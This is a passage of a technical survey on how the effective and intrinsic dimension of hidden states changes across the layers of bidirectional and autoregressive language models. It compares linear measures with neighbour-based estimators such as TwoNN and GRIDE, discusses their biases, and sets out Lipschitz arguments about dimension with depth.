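# Effective dimensionality of language model representations across the layers of bidirectional and autoregressive models

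## Hidden states and the two kinds of language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict parts of a text. It represents each word of the input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer changes that vector a little. The vector holds 768 numbers in BERT-base, a small, widely used model, and 4,096 in many larger models. The vectors that real text produces occupy far fewer dimensions than they have numbers. The effective dimension of a set of vectors is an estimate of how many dimensions the set uses.

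Researchers estimate effective dimensionality at each layer because it gives a rough picture of how a network processes text, and they can compute it without knowing what any single number in a vector means. The results may well depend on the kind of model. Bidirectional models such as BERT learn to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides, while autoregressive models such as GPT learn to predict the next word using only the words before it.

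### From text to hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) split "I love the food here. It's amazing!" into ten tokens, counting the full stop, the exclamation mark and the "'s" as one each. The model looks up a learned starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through its layers.

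Nearly all the models discussed here are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A Transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure but different learned weights. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It compares each token's vector with the vectors of the others, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the others' contributions using those weights. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer, so a 20-token text passing through 32 layers produces 640 hidden states.

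Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update, and the layer adds the update to what was already there. This is the residual connection, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Vectors can only be added if they have the same length, which is why Vaswani and colleagues gave every part of their model an output of 512 numbers. (The feed-forward part widens the vector to 2,048 numbers internally and then brings it back to 512.) The length of the hidden state, its ambient dimension, therefore stays constant from the first layer to the last. If the effective dimension rises or falls with depth, the vectors have changed their arrangement within a space whose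 size has not changed.

The formula does not guarantee that information survives and accumulates from layer to layer, although the same 2026 paper infers this from it. An update can cancel part of the vector it is added to, or add one component so large that it dominates the rest, and either can lower the effective dimension. The order of operations also differs between model families. BERT and the original Transformer rescale the vector after each addition (layer normalisation), so the plain sum above does not describe them exactly. Llama, Pythia and most recent models rescale only the input to each part and leave the running sum unchanged.

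### The causal mask and the two training tasks

In the sentence "The early bird catches the worm", the hidden state of "bird" can draw on all six words in a bidirectional model but only on "The early bird" in an autoregressive model. A causal mask enforces this limit. Before the softmax function turns the model's comparison scores into weights, the mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so those tokens get a weight of exactly zero. This matters for any measurement, because at every layer of an autoregressive model the first token's hidden state does not depend on the text that follows, and only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text.

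The training tasks differ along with the mask. An autoregressive model learns by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \Pr(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

the log-probability it gives to each token $x_i$ of a text given the tokens before it. Every position supplies a prediction to score. This task would be useless with attention open in both directions. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, point out, each word could then indirectly "see itself" through the layers, and the model could read off the answer.

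Their way round the problem was to hide some of the words. Given "The ___ bird catches the ___", the model has to recover "early" and "worm", and it maximises

$$\sum_{i \in A} \log \Pr(x_i \mid \bar{x}),$$

where $A$ is the set of positions chosen for prediction and $\bar{x}$ is the altered text. BERT's training picks 15% of the tokens. Of these, 80% give way to a special placeholder, 10% give way to a random token and 10% stay as they are, because the placeholder never turns up when people later use the model, and training on nothing else would leave a mismatch.

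Xiao and Zhu observe that next-token prediction is formally a special case of the masked task, with everything to the right masked. The two kinds of model still use the final hidden state differently. In a bidirectional model, the final vector at a masked position predicts the token at that same position. In an autoregressive model, the final vector at each position predicts the next token, so the vector at "bird" must predict "catches". The late layers of an autoregressive model must therefore turn a vector that began as one word into a prediction of another, which gives some reason to expect the two kinds of model to differ near the output.

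The attention mask and the training task nearly always change together, so it is hard to say which of them causes a difference between two models. Published models usually differ in other ways too. Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT for a fair comparison, but trained it on more text. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of these other differences by training the Ettin suite, which consists of pairs of bidirectional and autoregressive models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same layers and widths and are trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in attention mask and training task, but because both change at once, Ettin cannot separate their effects.

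In these pairs, the bidirectional models did better at classification and retrieval, and the autoregressive ones at generating text. Further training did not undo this. Weller and colleagues gave their autoregressive models another 50 billion tokens of masked-word training, but a 400-million-parameter bidirectional model still beat the converted 1-billion-parameter one at judging whether one sentence follows logically from another.

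### The models that recur

Outside researchers can inspect hidden states only in models they can run themselves, so most of the evidence comes from a fairly small set of open models.

| Model | Kind | Layers | Ambient dimension | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, BERT-large | bidirectional | 12, 24 | 768, 1,024 | masked words; next sentence |
| RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large | bidirectional | 12, 24 | 768, 1,024 | masked words |
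| DeBERTa-v3-base | bidirectional | 12 | 768 | spotting replaced tokens |
| ModernBERT-base, ModernBERT-large | bidirectional | 22, 28 | 768, 1,024 | masked words |
| GPT-2 small | autoregressive | 12 | 768 | next token |
| Pythia-6.9B | autoregressive | 32 | 4,096 | next token |
| Llama-3-8B | autoregressive | 32 | 4,096 | next token |

Facebook's RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but uses more training data and computation, and drops BERT's side task of judging whether one sentence follows another. The third version of DeBERTa, Microsoft's line of BERT successors, learns to detect tokens that a separate small model has swapped in, so bidirectional models are not always trained to predict masked words. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes ModernBERT, which raises the share of masked tokens to 30% and borrows several components from recent autoregressive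 models. Its tokens can attend to the full text only in every third layer. In the other layers, attention covers a sliding window of 128 tokens.

The autoregressive models include OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), Meta's Llama family, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia comes with its training data and with snapshots taken during training, so researchers can study how its geometry develops. Bidirectional models get less attention but are still in use. Weller and colleagues count 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025.

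These models have 12 to 32 layers, so layer 10 can be at a different relative depth in each. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) therefore plots results against depth as a percentage of the whole network, which is the sensible way to read any comparison across models.

### Two clouds of points

A hidden state of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. $N$ such hidden states from the same layer form a cloud of $N$ points, or equivalently a table with $N$ rows and 768 columns. Effective dimension is a property of this cloud, so a layer's effective dimension depends on the texts a researcher runs through it and the vectors they keep.

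Researchers commonly measure dimension on either an across-prompt cloud, which holds one vector per text, or a within-prompt cloud, which holds a vector for every token of a single text. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) built across-prompt clouds in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections (books, web text and encyclopedia articles) and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer. They split each collection's sequences into five batches, so each batch gave a cloud of 10,000 points per layer. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used within-prompt clouds in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They cut each of 2,244 texts to its first 1,024 tokens, measured each text's cloud separately and averaged the results.

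Scrambling the order of tokens can have opposite effects on the dimension of the two clouds. When Cheng and colleagues scrambled their source texts, the dimension of the across-prompt cloud fell in the middle layers. When Viswanathan and colleagues scrambled a text, the dimension of the within-prompt cloud rose. The dimension is also higher for across-prompt clouds, at around 40, than for within-prompt ones, at around 10. Viswanathan and colleagues explain this gap by arguing that the last tokens of many unrelated texts have little meaning in common, while the tokens of one coherent text have a good deal. Their argument explains the gap well, but it is less useful for explaining the fall under scrambling. Cheng and colleagues' interpretation is more helpful there. They suggest that a model can extract little from scrambled text, so the last tokens of different scrambled texts differ in fewer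 ways. Text length also differs between the studies, with 20 tokens in Cheng and colleagues' and 1,024 in Viswanathan and colleagues', although Cheng and colleagues repeated part of their work with 128 tokens and got very similar results.

Within-prompt clouds are also hard to compare between the two kinds of model because their points draw on different amounts of context. Every point in a bidirectional model's cloud can reflect the whole text, whereas a hidden state in an autoregressive model depends only on the tokens up to its position, which is ten tokens for the tenth and a thousand for the thousandth.

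Reducing a text's hidden states to a single vector is called pooling. Cheng and colleagues take the last token because in an autoregressive model it is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole text. With BERT, researchers usually take the first, a special classification token placed before every input. In an autoregressive model, that token would yield the same vector for every text. Skean and colleagues average the hidden states of all the tokens, which works for both kinds of model. BERT's first-token vector is trained directly only by the next-sentence task, and Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned, that is, trained further on labelled examples. RoBERTa and ModernBERT have no next-sentence task, so their pretraining does not train that vector directly at all. A low or odd dimension measured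 on first-token vectors may therefore reflect the pooling more than the layer.

### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

A sheet of paper curled into a loose scroll in a room has an ambient dimension of three, because the room has three dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is two, however it is curled, because a point's distances from the left and bottom edges of the sheet are enough to locate it. A linear dimension measures only spread along straight directions, and it comes out above two for the scroll because the points spread along three such directions. If the same sheet is rolled into a long, very thin tube, almost all the spread runs along the tube's length, and a linear dimension that weights directions by their variance drops to nearly one. Linear dimension can therefore be higher or lower than intrinsic dimension. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*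 (2026) makes the general point that such quantities measure different properties and need not agree.

The intrinsic dimension of language model representations is much smaller than their ambient dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22 in six models with ambient dimensions from 768 to 2,048, or 1 to 3 percent of the ambient dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 in models with ambient dimensions from 768 to 4,096, with no clear dependence on model size.

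The phrase "intrinsic dimension" also has an unrelated use. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) use it for the smallest number of trainable parameters with which fine-tuning reaches 90% of full performance, which is roughly 200 for RoBERTa-large on a paraphrase task. This number describes a training problem and is not comparable with the dimension of a cloud of hidden states.

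The interest in hidden-state dimension is partly practical. Skean and colleagues tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering, and in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percent on average. Anyone who wants to reuse a model's vectors therefore has to choose a layer, and a way to identify a good one without labelled data would help. The first question is how effective dimension changes with depth in bidirectional and autoregressive models, and whether the two kinds really differ. The
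 second is whether effective dimension can be used to choose a layer.

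## How effective dimension is measured

The answer to either question depends on which dimension a researcher computes. Linear measures are computed from the cloud's variance along straight directions. Neighbour-based measures estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between nearby points. The measures within each family are more closely related than their names suggest.

### Linear measures

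Linear measures start from a table of hidden states with one row per point. Subtracting the average row from every row centres the points at the origin. The covariance matrix of the centred table records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors, called the principal components, are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the points along one of them. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, and each linear measure reduces it to a single number.

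The simplest measure of effective dimension counts how many principal components it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variance. If a cloud of points has variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 along its first five principal components and none along the rest, the first four hold 7 of the 8 units of variance. A threshold of 80% then gives a dimension of 4, while a threshold of 99% gives 5. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) used the 99% threshold.

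No theory fixes the threshold, and the choice strongly affects the result. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, applied eight rules for turning a spectrum into a dimension to small neighbourhoods of point clouds of known dimension. For a Gaussian cloud that filled all 20 of its dimensions, the estimates ranged from 1 to 20. On a curved six-dimensional surface, two of the rules gave 11.1 and 5.9, both at the default setting of 0.05. Either rule could give the correct dimension, but only within a narrow range of settings, and nobody knows the correct dimension of hidden states in advance.

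The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $n$ directions have equal variance, it equals $n$, and if one direction has all the variance, it equals 1. In the example it is $8^2 / (16+1+1+1+1) = 64/20 = 3.2$. The effective rank starts from each direction's share of the variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

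$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The shares in the example are one half and four eighths. Their entropy is $\ln 4$, so the effective rank is 4.0.

Matrix entropy connects the two. Skean and colleagues compute it from the Gram matrix, which holds the inner product of every pair of hidden states. If the cloud is centred at the origin, this matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor that disappears when they are divided by their sum. The matrix entropy of order $\alpha$ is

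$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $S_\alpha$ becomes the ordinary entropy, and its exponential is the effective rank. At $\alpha = 2$, the exponential is the participation ratio. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a measure that amounts to the exponential at $\alpha = 1/2$. The "stable rank", the total variance divided by the largest variance, is the limit of the exponential as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The table gives the exponential of the entropy for the example, and for the same cloud with a sixth direction of variance 100 added.

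| Order | Name | Variances 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Variances 100, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of directions with any variance | 5 | 6 |
| 1/2 | Patnaik-Pearson dimension | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | effective rank | 4.0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | participation ratio | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| infinity | stable rank | 2 | 1.08 |

A higher order gives more weight to the largest variances, so the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. This weighting also lets one dominant direction push both measures close to 1 while the other five directions stay unchanged. The threshold count is less predictable. When the sixth direction is added, the count falls from 5 to 1 at a 90% threshold but stays at 5 at a 99% threshold.

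Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, give one definition that covers both the effective rank and the participation ratio. Under it, a measure is the exponential of a non-negative function of the variance shares. The function must reach its maximum, $\ln n$, only when all $n$ shares are equal, and must never fall when variance moves from a larger share to a smaller one. These measures agree at the extremes, but in between they can disagree about which of two clouds has the higher dimension.

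Papers define "effective rank" differently. Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli introduced the term in 2007. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes its version as normalising the singular values of the table, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Kowsher and colleagues normalise the variances themselves. In the example, normalising the singular values gives 4.8 and normalising the variances gives 4.0. With the dominant direction added, the figures are 3.5 and 1.44. Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that the effective rank never exceeds the exponential of the matrix entropy of order 1. But the two are equal when the variances are normalised, and the effective rank is larger when the singular values are normalised, so the theorem cannot be used to convert one paper's figures into another's.

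Matrix entropy is also logarithmic, so its changes look small. When entropy rises from 2 to 3, effective rank rises from about 7 to about 20.

### Neighbour-based measures

Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2. Their intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single angle locates each point. A circle resembles a line only at small scales, so an estimator has to use small neighbourhoods to recover the intrinsic dimension.

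The common estimators use the fact that the volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. If the points are spread evenly, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^d$. In high dimensions, a point's neighbours are therefore mostly at almost the same distance from it, and the ratio between the distances of successive neighbours is close to 1.

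**TwoNN** uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second-nearest, $r_2$. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced it. Let $\mu = r_2 / r_1$, and suppose that the density of points is even out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within a smaller ball of radius $r_2/x$ is the ratio of the two volumes, $x^{-d}$. But this is also the chance that $\mu$ is greater than $x$, so the cumulative distribution of the ratio is

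$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

The density does not appear in the formula, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. The method's main advantage is that it works even when the points are unevenly spread, as long as the density changes little between neighbours.

Half of the ratios lie below the median, so setting $F$ to one half gives a rule that works on a pocket calculator:

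$$d = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(\text{median } \mu)}$$

Small disturbances in the distances change the estimate much more when the dimension is high. A median ratio of 1.07 means about 10 dimensions, 1.035 means about 20, and 1.0175 means about 40. If the median shifted from 1.0175 to 1.02, the estimate would fall from 40 to 35. A shift of the same size at 10 dimensions would change the estimate by about 0.3.

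Researchers estimate the dimension from all the ratios, not just the median. Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, take each one's rank divided by the number of points as its value of $F$, plot $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln \mu$ and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimated dimension. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) gives an equivalent maximum-likelihood formula, the number of points divided by the sum of $\ln \mu$. Random error is not the main problem with these estimates. If the ratios were independent, the maximum-likelihood estimate would have a random error of about $d/\sqrt{N}$, or only 0.4 for a 40-dimensional cloud of 10,000 points.

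A few extreme ratios can distort the line fit. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points in 20 dimensions from a distribution with many distant outliers, and the fit gave an estimate of 6.05 dimensions. When they dropped the 10% of points with the highest ratios, the estimate rose to 22.16. Trimming hardly changed the estimate for a 14-dimensional hypercube (14.09 before, 13.91 after) or a curled two-dimensional sheet (2.01 both times), so they made it part of the method.

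**The Levina-Bickel estimator**, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point $x$. With $T_j(x)$ for the distance to the $j$-th of them, the estimate at that point is

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* prints the formula without the inverse, so anyone who copies it will get the reciprocal of the dimension. Binnie and colleagues note that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes the bias in large samples, and that the variance is then $d^2/(k-3)$. With 20 neighbours in 20 dimensions, the estimate at a single point has a standard deviation of almost 5, so researchers have to average over many points.

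Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the local estimates. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2005 that maximum likelihood gives the harmonic mean instead, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. Two points with local estimates of 5 and 20 have an ordinary mean of 12.5 and a harmonic mean of 8. In tests by Binnie and colleagues, the ordinary mean was very inaccurate for small $k$ and the harmonic mean was much better. With $k=2$ and the harmonic mean, the estimator is the same as the maximum-likelihood form of TwoNN.

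**GRIDE**, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, comes from Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. It compares neighbours further out, usually the $2k$-th with the $k$-th. Let $\mu$ be the ratio of the two distances. The ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour then fills a fraction $v = \mu^{-d}$ of the ball that reaches the $2k$-th. If the density of points is even out to the $2k$-th neighbour, $v$ follows a beta distribution,

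$$p(v) = \frac{[v(1-v)]^{k-1}}{B(k,k)}, \qquad 0 < v < 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function. At $k=1$ this is TwoNN again. For larger $k$ there is no formula for the best $d$, and a computer has to search for it.

The median ratio of the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour over the distance to the $k$-th is still $2^{1/d}$ at every $k$, so it still gives the dimension $d$. The $k$-th neighbour is the middle one of the $2k-1$ points closer than the $2k$-th, and it is as likely to fall in the inner half of the volume as in the outer half. As $k$ grows, the ratios cluster more tightly around the median. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots their distributions for 1, 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, and these overlap less and less as $k$ rises from 1 to 16 to 256. Each ratio is therefore more informative at a large $k$, but the density has to be even across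 a much larger neighbourhood.

### How the two families are related

TwoNN should come out close to the participation ratio for a Gaussian cloud, by the following argument. The squared distance between two random points is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, with weights proportional to the variances. Hadfield approximates this sum with a scaled chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, matching the mean and variance. This makes $\nu$ the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is the participation ratio. When squared distances follow this distribution, small distances behave like those in a space of $\nu$ dimensions, so TwoNN should return about $\nu$.

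This is the participation ratio if the weights are variances, as in the distance formula. Hadfield's final definition uses singular values instead, which gives 4.5 for the example cloud, while variances give 3.2. The approximation matches typical distances, but TwoNN depends on the smallest ones. As more points are added, nearest neighbours become close in all five directions, and the TwoNN estimate moves towards 5. Any agreement between the two measures is therefore limited to sparse samples, but high-dimensional samples are nearly always sparse.

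These measures can disagree even for simple clouds. Hadfield gives the example of a cloud of 1,000 points in the plane with a Patnaik-Pearson dimension of 1.51 and a TwoNN dimension of 1.94. The Patnaik-Pearson dimension is low because the cloud as a whole is stretched, while the TwoNN dimension is close to 2 because the cloud still fills the plane around each point.

Cheng and Antonello expect the linear dimension to be at least as large as the intrinsic one, because a $d$-dimensional surface needs at least $d$ straight directions to contain it. This holds if every direction with any variance is counted, but it can fail for the measures they use, as it did for the thin tube of paper. For example, a Gaussian cloud with variances 100, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 6, but a 99% threshold count of 5 and a participation ratio of 1.16.

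### Choices that change the answer

**Centring.** Skean and colleagues define matrix entropy on the Gram matrix of the raw hidden states, while Schulte and Rügamer subtract the mean first. Suppose the cloud with variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 is centred 10 units from the origin, along a sixth direction in which it does not vary. With centring, the participation ratio is 3.2. Without centring, the offset adds an eigenvalue of $10^2 = 100$ to the spectrum, and the participation ratio is 1.16.

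Hidden states are often far off centre. Schulte and Rügamer found that the last-token vectors of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. If the vectors had equal lengths, a similarity of 0.8 would put at least 80% of the uncentred spectrum into one eigenvalue, and the participation ratio could not exceed about 1.6, however much the vectors varied around their mean. In such a model, an uncentred measure mostly reflects how far the vectors' mean is from the origin. Neighbour-based measures avoid this problem because shifting all the vectors equally does not change the distances between them. Linear measures can be centred, but centring cannot remove an extreme value that occurs in only one token, as happens with massive activations.

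**Choice of vectors.** Skean and colleagues call matrix entropy "prompt entropy" when they compute it on the token vectors within one prompt, and "dataset entropy" when they compute it across prompts, with each prompt represented by the average of its token vectors. Averaging shrinks the variation that is independent from token to token and keeps what the tokens share, so averaged vectors and last-token vectors from the same layer will usually have different spectra. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* uses two last-token vectors from each layer, the feed-forward update and the hidden state after that update is added. A varied update can leave the hidden state's dimension almost unchanged if the hidden state is much larger in magnitude.

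Before the first layer of an autoregressive model, a token's vector depends only on the token itself and, in some models, its position. Prompts of equal length that end in the same token therefore have identical final-token vectors. The distance between these vectors is zero, so the ratio in TwoNN is undefined. Researchers have to remove the duplicates or skip that layer, and estimates for the earliest layers may be unreliable.

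**The number of points.** A centred cloud of $N$ points can never have more than $N-1$ dimensions, whatever the ambient dimension. The effect of a small sample sets in well before that limit. For independent points from a Gaussian cloud, the participation ratio of the sample is roughly given by

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{PR}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

A true participation ratio of 10 is measured as 6.7 with 20 points and as 9.9 with 1,024 points. A cloud spread equally in all 4,096 dimensions would appear to have about 2,900 with 10,000 points. Sample size is therefore a minor issue for across-prompt clouds with a few dozen dimensions and thousands of points, but a serious one for within-prompt clouds of short texts, where a longer text will have a higher measured participation ratio simply because it is longer.

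Sample size sets the distance scale at which neighbour-based measures estimate dimension. The distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and a trillion times as many in 40. With 10,000 points in a 40-dimensional cube, the nearest neighbour is typically more than half a side length away, so the neighbourhood is hardly local.

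The estimated dimension can depend on the scale, meaning the distance between neighbouring points. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat two-dimensional sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. With more points, the neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distances between them and the estimate rose. With very few points, it dropped towards 1. The researchers advise varying the scale and looking for a plateau in the estimate.

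GRIDE varies the scale without discarding points, and researchers choose the scale in different ways. Cheng and Antonello pick a $k$ in a range where the estimate is stable. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does the same and lists the chosen $k$ for every model and training snapshot. Schulte and Rügamer average over six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. GRIDE dimensions that two papers report for the same layer can therefore be different quantities. Stability across these scales is also weak evidence that the estimate would hold at a substantially different distance, because in an evenly filled 40-dimensional cloud the 64th neighbour is only about 11% further away than the first.

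### Tests on data of known dimension

The true dimension of a set of hidden states is unknown, so estimators can be checked directly only on artificial data. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeated this 20 times for each dimension, and ran TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours. Both estimators gave values below the true dimension, and the gap grew drastically as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not fix the underestimation. When they placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces of different dimensions, the estimates hardly changed. The underestimation therefore comes from having too few points for the true dimension of the data, not from the length of the hidden-state vector, 768 or 4,096.

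Part of the reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its edge. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of a disc's area, but 99.5% of a 50-dimensional ball's volume. Almost every point is therefore missing neighbours on one side, which breaks the assumption of even density. Balls and cubes are special in this respect, though. Binnie and colleagues point out that other shapes, such as a sphere stretched into a tube, keep the same share of their volume near the edge in any dimension.

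They also tested two six-dimensional surfaces, a sphere and the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, with 2,500 points each. As they increased the number of neighbours, the Levina-Bickel estimate settled below 6 for the sphere and above 6 for the rotations. So there is no general correction factor, and one tuned on spheres would make the estimate worse for the rotations. Facco and colleagues found that TwoNN overestimates the dimension of Gaussian clouds and of cubes with edges, which is the opposite of the bias Schulte and Rügamer reported. But Facco and colleagues only tested up to dimension 20, and the later tests went well beyond it, so I would trust the later result for higher dimensions.

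Across their test surfaces, Binnie and colleagues found that most estimators were reliable up to about six dimensions and increasingly inaccurate above that, generally because they underestimated the dimension. TwoNN and GRIDE often needed only 625 to 1,250 points to get a low-dimensional surface right. On the harder surfaces, most estimates improved only slowly as the sample grew to 5,000 points. Gaussian noise in the surrounding space, even with a standard deviation of 0.01, pushed some estimates well above the true dimension when the surface had far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A few outliers had little effect on most methods. Curvature lowered the Levina-Bickel estimate slightly, and more so with more neighbours.

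The published estimates for hidden states, around 10 within a prompt and around 40 across prompts, are above the range in which the estimators did well in these tests. Researchers usually treat them as lower bounds and trust the shape of the curve across layers. If the underestimate grows with the true dimension, the curve's peaks are flatter than they should be but still in the right places. Schulte and Rügamer reject even this, arguing that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, but the estimates do rise. Whether or not they are right, neighbour-based estimates are much more reliable for comparing layers measured with the same texts, number of points and scale than as absolute figures.

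| Measure | Mostly reflects | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Components for a variance threshold | how many straight directions hold most of the variance | the threshold, centring |
| Participation ratio | the few largest variances | one dominant direction, centring, very small samples |
| Effective rank and matrix entropy | the whole spectrum, with more weight on small variances | one dominant direction, centring, singular values or variances, sample size |
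| Levina-Bickel | distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours | $k$, the type of average, edges, high true dimension |
| TwoNN | distances to the two nearest neighbours | fine noise, duplicates, extreme ratios, high true dimension |
| GRIDE | distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours | $k$, curvature and uneven density at large $k$, high true dimension |

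## What theory says about dimension across layers

A trained network is a fixed function, so we can prove limits on what its layers do to a set of points without measuring the points. Schulte and Rügamer use such a limit to argue that the true dimension never rises from one layer to the next. If so, the rising estimates in the early layers of most networks reflect something other than a rise in true dimension. Kowsher and colleagues offer a proof that bidirectional representations have at least as high an effective dimension as one-way ones. Work on "rank collapse" concerns the tendency of attention to make the representations of all the tokens in a text alike.

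### The argument that dimension cannot rise

A map is Lipschitz if, for some number $L$, it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of $L$. Stretching, folding and crumpling a rubber sheet are all Lipschitz maps, and none of them can turn the sheet into a solid block.

Schulte and Rügamer make this precise with the pointwise dimension, which describes how quickly the probability inside a small ball shrinks as the ball does. For a distribution $\mu$ and a ball $B(x,r)$ of radius $r$ around the point $x$, it is

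$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

The dimension at a point $x$ is $d$ if the probability in a ball of radius $r$ around $x$ falls in proportion to $r^d$ as $r$ shrinks. A Lipschitz map $f$ sends every point within $r$ of $x$ to a point within $Lr$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as much probability as the original ball, so its probability cannot fall faster than $r^d$. The constant $L$ does not affect the limit, so the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most $d$. A similar proof works for the Hausdorff dimension, which is defined for a set of points rather than a distribution. Both results also hold for data on several separate surfaces.

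Linear maps, the usual activation functions, residual additions and normalisation are all Lipschitz, as is any composition of them. Lipschitz maps cannot raise dimension, so the true dimension should stay level or fall with depth. But neighbour-based estimates rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and in image networks. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

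### Whether attention meets the condition

The argument does not cover standard self-attention, which *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves is not Lipschitz. The attention weights depend on products of the input vectors, so a small change can have a larger effect when the vectors are longer, and no single $L$ covers all inputs. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound also grows with the length of the text.

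Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge that attention has no global Lipschitz constant and restrict their claim to bounded inputs, on which attention is Lipschitz. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that attention with a causal mask is also Lipschitz on bounded inputs. Pointwise dimension depends only on arbitrarily small balls, so the argument needs only a Lipschitz constant near each point, which attention always has. The lack of a global constant therefore doesn't explain why estimates of dimension rise across layers.

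### Why the theorem misses the last-token cloud

A stronger objection is that the theorem relates a cloud to its image under a map, and the last-token cloud at one layer is not the image of the last-token cloud at the previous layer. Because of attention, the last token's new hidden state also depends on the states of all the earlier tokens.

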